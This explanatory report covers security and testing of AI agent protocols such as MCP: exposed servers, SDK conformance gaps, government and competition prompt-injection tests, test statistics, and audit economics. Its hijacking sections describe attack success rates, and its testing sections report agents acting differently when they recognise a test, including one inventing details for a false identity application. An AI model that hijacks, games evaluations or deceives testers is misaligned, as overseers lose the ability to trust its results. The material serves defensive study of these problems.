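Sohail's results also suggest why some groups of servers require logins far more often than others. Smithery puts a login in front of every server it hosts, and 53 of the 56 reachable servers there required one. The other three failed to connect properly, so none was open. Among the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery, but this is the best evidence so far that a control can reach almost all servers if someone switches it on for them. Padilla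 recommends that SDKs take the same approach by turning OAuth on by default for servers on the internet and requiring a deliberate step to turn it off.

### When an open server is harmless

Suppose a hotel chain runs an MCP server that returns room prices. Anyone can see those prices on its website, so requiring a login would protect very little and would turn away travel assistants that might have brought customers. If the chain adds a tool that cancels bookings or looks up guests, running the server without a login becomes dangerous. The risk of leaving a server open depends on whether the data is private, whether the tools can change anything, and what other systems the server can reach.

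In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports that on 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking, it counted 12,520 MCP services that it could read without logging in. It sorted many of them by the names of their tools. Of these, 411 were for financial markets, mostly supplying prices and other read-only data, and 61 were for travel and booking. More worryingly, 1,056 offered direct access to a database and 687 offered control over a computer, such as running commands on it.

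Censys didn't run any of the tools, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Some servers may have required another credential to run a tool, and others were probably demonstrations that weren't connected to real systems. One server's name suggested that it belonged to a company's live systems, and it appeared to expose many secret keys. Censys thinks it was probably a decoy of the kind security researchers set up to study attackers.

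Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, put online without a login. Anyone who found it could have read more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers don't give the size of their sample, so we can't use it to estimate how common such cases are. But if only one in 100 of the 3,233 open servers in their study were like this, there would be about 32.

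Many open servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, which suggests that a large share were short experiments. Only nine of the 41 servers he rated most dangerous had gone. An average over all open servers can therefore be misleading, because the riskiest ones may stay online longest.

A login protects a server from strangers, but it doesn't protect an agent from a malicious server. It can also make poisoned tool descriptions harder to find. All seven open servers passed Sohail's automated safety scan, but the scan couldn't examine the 63 behind logins.

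### Controls that exist but have faults

Servers that require a login can also implement it insecurely. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They counted 325 flaws and obtained nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. The most common type affected 96.6% of the servers and involved dynamic client registration, the feature that MCP's maintainers now plan to remove.

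The 119 were not typical of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the study. The researchers could automatically test only servers that let their software register itself, and just 1,118 advertised this. They then removed duplicates and broken servers, along with 316 that had strict company access controls. The better-protected servers were therefore among the least likely to reach the final test. All 119 had a flaw, but the proportion may be much lower among the rest.

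Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities from his tests. He checked them himself before telling the maintainers. When he wrote the paper, he had published 19 and was withholding the rest to allow time for fixes. He tested only servers that accepted connections without a login, so his results provide little evidence about servers that require one.

In the three published cases he describes in detail, the server failed to check what a caller had sent, and its maintainers later fixed the problem. MCP's rule that servers MUST validate inputs did not get these developers to do so, perhaps because a server that skips the check works normally until someone attacks it. Flaws in the shared SDKs can leave even careful developers' servers without proper checks, because the developers may assume that the library does the checking for them.

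### What agent makers disclose about safety testing

Measurements of servers and open-source code can't show what happens inside a commercial agent, so outsiders depend on what its maker publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles that information for 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Experts filled in 45 items for each agent from public documents and demonstrations, and a second person checked each entry. The experts didn't test the agents. The index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, so it misses a year of rapid change in the industry.

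MCP was the most common standard, with support from 20 of the 30 agents. Six supported A2A, all of them products for businesses. Information about safety was much scarcer:

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about testing by a third party | 23 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
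| Published scores on tests of ability | 9 |

At least 15 of the 20 agents that supported MCP had no published results from internal safety testing, since 25 agents had none and only ten agents lacked MCP support. Adopting the protocol plainly didn't bring a habit of reporting safety results. Nobody designed MCP to do that, but a buyer would be mistaken to take MCP support as a sign of general good practice.

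The index uses "none" when the researchers confirmed that something was absent and "none found" when they found no public information about it. Most of the gaps are of the second kind, so what appears to be missing may still exist. For example, HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, said that an outside firm had tried to break into its system, but it published neither the method nor the results, so outsiders can't judge how good the test was.

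A company may have sensible reasons for keeping test results private. The results could help attackers, or a contract might restrict who can see them. Companies that sell to businesses often share security reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. Suppose 18 of the 30 agents had undergone internal safety tests, including the five with published results. Then 13 of the 25 agents without published results would have been tested, and a reader of the index who assumed that none of the 25 had been tested would be wrong about more than half of them.

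A lack of published safety results is still weak evidence of a problem, because a company with impressive results has a reason to advertise them. Nine agents had published capability scores, but Staufer and colleagues often found no safety results for them. The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

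## What conformance and behavioural tests detect

In mid-2026, the official MCP SDKs for Python and TypeScript both passed every applicable check in MCP's own conformance suite. Sun and colleagues compared the same versions with the specification and confirmed that the Python SDK failed to enforce 13 rules and the TypeScript SDK 19. The SDKs' developers reproduced these gaps. The official suite had run 42 checks on each SDK and detected none of the gaps. A second suite, from the company Yaw Labs, also missed them and gave the SDKs grades of 96 and 94.

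An SDK with 19 known gaps can therefore still meet the 100% pass rate for the top tier.

### Why the official suite missed the gaps

The official suite connects to a running server, runs 30 scenarios and compares the server's responses with the rules. Most of the messages it sends are valid, so it is good at checking whether a server handles valid requests correctly but reveals little about how the SDK handles invalid ones. A tester can deliberately send invalid messages, but if the testing program uses an official SDK, that SDK may block them.

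Sun and colleagues' program, MCPGuard, starts from the specification instead. MCP publishes part of its rules as a schema that software can read, and MCPGuard compares each limit in the schema with the matching field in the SDK. For the cost-priority field that the Python SDK accepted at 1001, the comparison looks like this:

```
Specification:  costPriority is a number from 0 to 1
Python SDK:     costPriority is any number, or absent
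```

MCPGuard then builds a message that breaks the rule and gives it to the SDK. The TypeScript SDK enforces this limit. The official suite could have caught the Python SDK's error only by sending a number outside the range.

Many of MCP's rules exist only in prose. For these, MCPGuard has a language model compare each rule with the relevant code and flag possible omissions, which MCPGuard then investigates. Only 5 of the 39 omissions that the model flagged were confirmed, so a developer who relied on the model's reading alone would have investigated mostly false alarms. Of the 44 mismatches with the schema, 27 were confirmed.

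Many of the gaps are minor. Of the 27 that came from the schema, 21 are omitted format checks, such as whether a web address is properly formed. The five that came from prose rules could matter more, and one concerns authorisation. Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers fix the gaps, so outsiders can't yet judge how dangerous they are.

To see whether the gaps reached real products, the researchers sent malformed values to 32 public servers built with TypeScript, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 accepted two badly formed web addresses in the opening handshake. The researchers also asked each server for a piece of data under a malformed name. Of the 21 servers that offered this function, 15 rejected the request, five looked for the data and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request. When a server was about to use a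 malformed value, its own code often caught the error that the SDK had missed.

These results concern the November 2025 version of MCP. The July revision removed the handshake, so the newer SDKs need a fresh test. The obvious improvement is to add messages that software should reject to the official suite. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), which describes a proposed system for identifying and finding agents, recommends that its own conformance tests check that software rejects malformed credentials and repeated copies of old requests, and that valid requests work.

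### Omitted rules and missing rules

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) is a larger but less precise study that covered all ten official MCP SDKs. It counted 275 rules in a mid-2025 version of the specification, of which only 59 (21.5%) were obligations that applied in every situation. The rest were recommendations, options, or obligations that applied only under certain conditions. The study's tool, which also uses a language model, flagged 1,270 cases in which an SDK omitted a rule. Experts checked a sample and found that about 86% of the flagged cases were correct on average, but only 65% were for the Python SDK.

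Yang and colleagues' figures for the ten SDKs imply that developers left out roughly 46% of both the optional and the mandatory rules in MCP. Making a rule mandatory therefore seems to have done little to get it into the SDKs, although some mandatory rules may be meant for the applications built on top. Yang and colleagues blame the omissions mainly on MCP's many optional rules. Most of the omitted rules were optional, but so are most of MCP's rules overall.

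The tool also marked all but five of the 1,270 omissions as potentially exploitable, so this label does little to help maintainers decide what to fix first. Maintainers' responses to individual reports are better evidence that some of the problems are real. The researchers submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five of those high priority. The maintainers also invited the researchers to contribute to MCP's conformance tests.

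A conformance test can catch an SDK that breaks a rule, but if the specification lacks the rule, somebody has to write it first. Different people have to fix these two problems. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) drew up 11 security principles and checked five agent protocols against them, using mathematical models that explore every sequence of steps within a small system. They found failures in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. In some cases, the software broke an existing rule. For example, MCP says that servers MUST clean up their tools' outputs, but the official SDK that the researchers examined did no cleaning. In other cases, the specification had no rule to break. A2A sets no limit on the authority that one agent can pass to another, so a developer who ignores the problem is still following the specification.

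Zheng and Zhang also modelled systems that combine protocols, and 20 of the 21 security properties they checked failed. Suppose the travel assistant must ask the traveller before it pays through an MCP tool, but can also hand the payment to another agent over A2A, which has no such step. Both connections could pass their own conformance tests while the assistant spends her money without asking. The count of 20 doesn't show how often deployed systems fail, because the study is preliminary, its models have only two or three agents, and the 11 principles are the researchers' own. The researchers are also withholding some findings until developers have had time to respond.

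### Controls that no protocol defines

Kang and Diponegoro looked for missing rules more systematically, by checking whether five protocols define six things that a group of agents would need to make decisions under human control. They marked each item in each protocol as supported, partial or absent, and none was fully supported in any protocol.

| | MCP | A2A | ACP (IBM) | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
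| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Structured debate | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Recording dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Records that allow a replay of the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

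ANP, the Agent Network Protocol, routes messages between agents. A travel assistant has little use for voting or dissent, so those rows matter mainly to companies whose agents make decisions together, but escalation matters to almost everyone. MCP lets a server ask the user for information, such as a missing date, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because the protocol doesn't define when a decision has to go to a person. Such a rule might cover any payment above £500, or any booking the agent is unsure about.

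The study covers only what the protocols themselves defined as of June 2026, and a travel company can still build such a rule into its own product. But no conformance test can check the rule, because no protocol contains it. If the company's escalation step never triggers, the assistant will still score 100%, and only a test of its behaviour could reveal the fault.

### Government tests of hijacking

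The most common behavioural test of an agent's security is an attempted prompt injection, which the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, calls agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, an agent doing an ordinary task comes across text with instructions to do something harmful.

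The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model but was then one of the best at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the simulated office tasks, and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time in that test. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, which they were not designed for.

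A company that used only the old attacks could truthfully have reported that its agent resisted 89% of them.

CAISI also repeated attacks involving five harmful tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious program. On average, 57% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt, and 80% succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The average also hid large differences between the tasks, so CAISI recommends reporting them separately. An agent that often sends harmless emails to strangers is less worrying than one that occasionally hands over a customer's files.

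### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Competitions attract many more attackers than a government laboratory employs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize fund. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 leading models from 2025, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. The researchers include staff of several companies whose models were tested, but the attackers didn't know which model they were attacking.

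The results for the best and worst models depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Successful attacks from the whole competition that worked when rerun on this model | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attacks, but attackers beat it in more than a third of the scenarios, so a company using the model could accurately advertise the first figure and a critic could accurately reply with the second. The number of attempts also includes drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions, the attackers' success rate for all models together rises from 3.2% to 12.8%.

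Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that criminals would rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single exchange. But a criminal can keep going for longer than three weeks, or spread an attack over several exchanges, which the rules didn't allow.

The reruns show that reusing old attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who had used only those attacks would have reported a perfect score for a model that participants had beaten in 13 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which summarises the same study, argues that security tests have to keep changing because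 real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

### Joint tests by nine governments and institutions

A joint exercise by government AI institutes came closer to testing for mistakes like the San José booking, which involve no attacker. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested two agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information, giving each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise took place in July 2025, when the institutes met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

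Some users in the test asked for something harmful, some tasks contained planted instructions, and other tasks were innocent but ambiguous. In one ambiguous task, the agent had to send information to a person when several contacts had the same name, and the safe response was to ask which one the user meant.

Averaged across the languages, the larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. A low pass rate can come from incompetence as well as from unsafe behaviour, because refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, and so did misusing a tool in some of the ambiguous tasks. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

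The institutes also tested whether AI models could do the marking. The two AI judges' marks differed from those of human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case, a judge's output mentioned that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. The disagreement was often as large as the 23-point difference between the two agents, so a company that relied on an AI judge might not be able to tell which agent was safer.

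The agents also did each task in this part of the exercise only once. In a separate part, on cybersecurity skills, two other models attempted each task ten times. On Intercode, a set of 79 hacking exercises, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 57% of the tasks, and the other in 49%. With only one run per task, many of the results would have depended on chance. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs per task may be enough for a test of this kind. Seah and colleagues also found that the choice of exercises affected the success rate more than any setting they varied, such as the agent's instructions or its computation budget.

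### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the travel company tests its assistant on 5,000 bookings, chosen at random from those its customers make, and finds no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant fails with probability p on each booking, independently of the others, the chance of 5,000 successes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 5,000 times. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

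```
(1 − p)^5000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%
```

The test is therefore consistent with any failure rate up to 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company with 100,000 bookings would get 60 wrong. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials when none of them fail.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100,000 bookings |
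|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 299 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The calculation works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the company tried 50 different bookings 100 times each, it would also have 5,000 trials, but they would cover only 50 kinds of trip. The test would not rule out the assistant always failing on nearly 6% of the kinds of trip that customers request.

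A random sample can also miss a rare problem. Suppose one booking in 1,000 involves an ambiguous city name, and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong. The overall failure rate is then 0.02%, and the company has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 random bookings. If it tested 300 ambiguous bookings instead, it could expect about 60 failures. A good test therefore includes both a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a set of hard cases to find where the assistant fails.

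Attackers change the calculation because they can choose the hard cases and try again. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 100 independent attempts is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%
```

At the 0.5% attack success rate of the best model in the competition, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is still 39%. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page may get 100 attempts in an hour without further work.

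Real attempts are not fully independent. In CAISI's tests, a fifth of the attacks never worked in 25 attempts, whereas practically all of them would have if each had had the same 57% chance every time. Attacks evidently failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. Repeating an attack on one well-protected agent may therefore achieve less than the formula predicts. An attacker who can reach 100 different agents doesn't have this problem, because even if 99% of agents always resist and 1% always give in, the chance of finding a weak one among 100 chosen at random is 63%.

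### Why a good result may not last

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. A new model may well be safer. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on its predecessor. Changing the settings can also matter, as one version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 resisted slightly more attacks when it reasoned before answering. The company can't know in advance whether a change will make the agent more or less safe, so it needs to test again.

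New tools have a similar effect. In the competition, 8.9% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when the model called tools through software, but 16.2% did when it operated a computer through the screen. Tools may also be dangerous in combination. A tool that reads the traveller's passport details and a tool that sends email are each useful, but together they give an attacker a way to steal the details. An assistant with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, which is more than most companies could test.

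A test result can also mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of real bookings but recognises nine out of ten tests and makes no mistakes in those. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

In the joint exercise, by contrast, recognising a test sometimes led an agent to behave less safely. One agent invented personal details for a false application for a government identity number, apparently because it thought the task was a simulation, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused a real request, in which case the test made it look less safe than it was. In the English-language tests, the institutes noticed at least two such cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller one. They blamed much of this on unrealistic tools, which they could improve.

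Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same group of institutes, describes measuring unspoken recognition as an open research question. Until researchers can measure it, they cannot correct test scores for it. A company can partly compensate by comparing test results with a sample of real bookings, checked afterwards.

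### What a test report should contain

The guide tells testers to keep full logs, record the exact model and settings, state how uncertain the results are, and check AI judges against people. It covers automated tests of models and leaves attacks and most questions about agents to other documents, but it says many of its practices also apply to agents. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a manual for the same proposed system as the Yellow Paper, says each conformance check should specify its input, setup, steps, expected output and the consequences of failure. It also warns that other developers' versions don't necessarily conform just because the reference software passes.

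Put together with the results above, this advice suggests what a hotel chain should expect to find in a report on the travel assistant.

| Part of the report | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim under test, such as "books the trip the customer meant" |
| System | The model and its provider, the settings and instructions, and every tool with its permissions |
| Conformance | Which rules the tester checked, which bad messages the software had to reject, and which rules have no check |
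| Tasks | How the tester chose them, how many were different, and how often the agent repeated each one |
| Attackers | Their skill, time and knowledge of the system, and whether they designed attacks for this agent |
| Results | Failures and attempts for each type of harm, with a range of uncertainty |
| Marking | Who or what judged the results, and how often people agreed with an AI judge |
| Recognition | How often the agent mentioned being in a test, and how it behaved when it did |
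| Records | Where the full logs are and who may inspect them |
| Retesting | Which changes make the results out of date, such as a new model or a new payment tool |

The report doesn't have to publish the attacks. After the competition, the organisers released their testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 were against Qwen, and none had worked on a closed model. The organisers gave each AI company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes.

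## Whether audits and certificates stay informative

Certificates for AI agents are too new to have much of a record, but factories, websites and medical devices have been certified for decades. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) supplies the basic theory, showing that a qualification can be informative to employers if it is easier for able people to get than for others.

### When everyone can pass

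Suppose a certificate is worth 100 to any travel company that holds one, because it brings in contracts. A careful company can get it for 40, since it already does most of what the auditor looks for. A careless company would have to spend 150 on repairs and extra staff. But if the auditor reads only documents, the careless company can buy templates and pass for 30.

| | Careful company's gain | Careless company's gain |
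|---|---|---|
| Auditor tests the controls | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Auditor reads only documents | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 30 = 70 |

A customer such as a hotel chain can treat a certificate as evidence that a company is careful if the auditor tests the company's controls, because then only careful companies apply. If the auditor only reads documents, all companies apply, and the certificate doesn't help the customer tell which ones are careful.

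Buyers would eventually notice and pay less. If 60% of certified companies are careful, the certificate might be worth 60. Careful companies then gain 20 and careless ones 30, so both keep paying for it. If only 35% are careful, the certificate is worth 35. Careful companies would lose 5 by renewing it, while careless ones would still gain 5. Only careless companies would then have a reason to renew, and until buyers noticed, holding a certificate would be a sign of carelessness.

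When buyers require a certificate, it becomes worth as much as the contracts a company would lose without it. Suppose those contracts are worth 200. A careless company now gains 50 even after spending the full 150 on repairs. Everyone is certified in this case too, so the hotel chain can't use the certificate to pick the best company, but it can rely on all of them to meet a minimum. A required certificate is therefore still useful, as long as a company can't pass without doing the work.

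Surprise inspections can make cheating more expensive. Suppose repairs cost a company 150 and sham documents cost 30. If a company with sham documents has a 20% chance of being inspected, and getting caught costs it 600, cheating costs 30 + (0.2 × 600) = 150 on average, the same as the repairs. With a larger penalty, cheating would cost more than the repairs.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

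Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to hire environmental auditors since 1996. The auditors measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. They had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

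Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
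- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported most readings as just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

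The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

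Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to reinforce one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor known for leniency would win more business even with back-checks. Some false reporting survived the changes. The factories had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. A similar reform might achieve less where nobody punishes bad results.

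### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

There is real-world evidence that a certificate might mark out the worse companies. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman compared the sites that had the seal with test results from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for spyware and tested whether they sent spam by signing up with single-use email addresses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

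Edelman's study covered more than 500,000 popular sites. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, his summary, reports that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of the others. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have been slightly warier. Edelman (2006) argued that certifiers have little reason to enforce tough rules when they charge for each certificate and earn nothing from a rejection.

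TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, because a dubious website could improve enough to get the seal and still be worse than an ordinary one that never applied. A site might also meet TRUSTe's standards, which concerned informed choice about personal data, and still do badly on SiteAdvisor's tests. But the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case in 2014.

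A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it had slight positive value. Commercial certifiers can evidently do better than TRUSTe did, even when the websites they certify pay them.

### Holding a certificate and practising it

ISO 14001 does for environmental management roughly what ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. A certified company has to set goals, assign responsibilities and check its progress, but the standard doesn't limit how much it pollutes. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied whether companies' results depended on how thoroughly they implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary of their paper, certified companies that had invested little in maintaining their systems performed no better environmentally than companies that had never adopted the standard. Yin and Schmeidler, in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental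 Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, suggest that such differences in implementation may explain why the standard's results vary so much.

Other research found real improvement. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than the rest, after accounting for past pollution and compliance records. For ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality management, Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) found that certified companies in California were more likely to survive than similar uncertified ones, and that their sales and employment grew faster. These results don't directly measure product quality, and well-run companies may have been more likely to seek certification. Naveh and Marcus's *Achieving Competitive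 Advantage through Implementing a Replicable Management Standard* (2005) found that companies gained from ISO 9001's predecessor when they used it in daily work, which fits Aravind and Christmann's result.

These findings are compatible. Suppose half of the certified factories cut their pollution by 20%, while the other half file the paperwork and cut nothing. Certified factories have cut pollution by 10% on average, but a buyer can't tell from a certificate which kind of factory it came from. A hotel chain that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the travel company has the same problem. The chain could ask to see the last few faults the company found in its assistant and when it fixed them. A company that only files the paperwork would struggle to produce such a list.

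### Announced visits to a breast implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. To sell them in the EU, PIP needed a certificate, and European law required an approved body to assess its quality system. PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to do this.

According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had told employees to hide the truth from the inspectors. The woman who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone.

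French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had the implants. A British government review found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health. A French criminal court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

The Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A certifier could therefore meet its general duties and still miss the fraud. But in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU has since required certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

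PIP's case is unusual because the company set out to deceive its auditor, while most weak controls have more ordinary causes. But AI agents also attract fraudsters, and an audit that relies on a company's own account of its product is least useful when the company is committing fraud.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over the reports that software companies rely on today began in March 2026. The start-up Delve sells software that automates compliance work, including preparation for the SOC 2 reports that many business customers ask for. *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver, alleged that the audit reports of the company's customers were fraudulent. DeepDelver worked for one of those customers and based the claims partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to confidential reports.

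According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a post by another compliance company, 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used the same template, and the auditor's conclusions were filled in before customers had supplied any evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

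Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their conclusions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors reuse a lot of standard language. It would be much harder to explain an auditor reaching a conclusion about six months of records before the six months were over. If that happened, hundreds of companies may hold reports that are little evidence of their security. Delve's defence also depends on how much work the auditors did, which customers can't easily check from a finished report.

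### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the Gujarat experiment, factories couldn't choose or dismiss their auditor, a central fund paid the auditor, some measurements were repeated, and a regulator could punish a bad result. Certificates for agents have few of these features so far, and AIUC-1's auditors depend on AIUC's approval and on the customers who hire them. AI companies have recently invited outside evaluators into their offices. These evaluators examine AI models and the companies that build them, rather than products such as the travel assistant, but the same questions about independence arise.

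Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports, but it can require redactions of certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

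OpenAI followed a month later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

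| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR raises its own money; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing |
| Access | Three visits a year | Internal tools, and employees who may share information | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records |
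| Publication | Reports go to the regulator | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Penalty for a bad result | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | None under the agreement | None under the agreement; the full report goes to a board committee |

The evaluators are better placed than Gujarat's old auditors in one respect, because they don't depend on fees from the companies they assess. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

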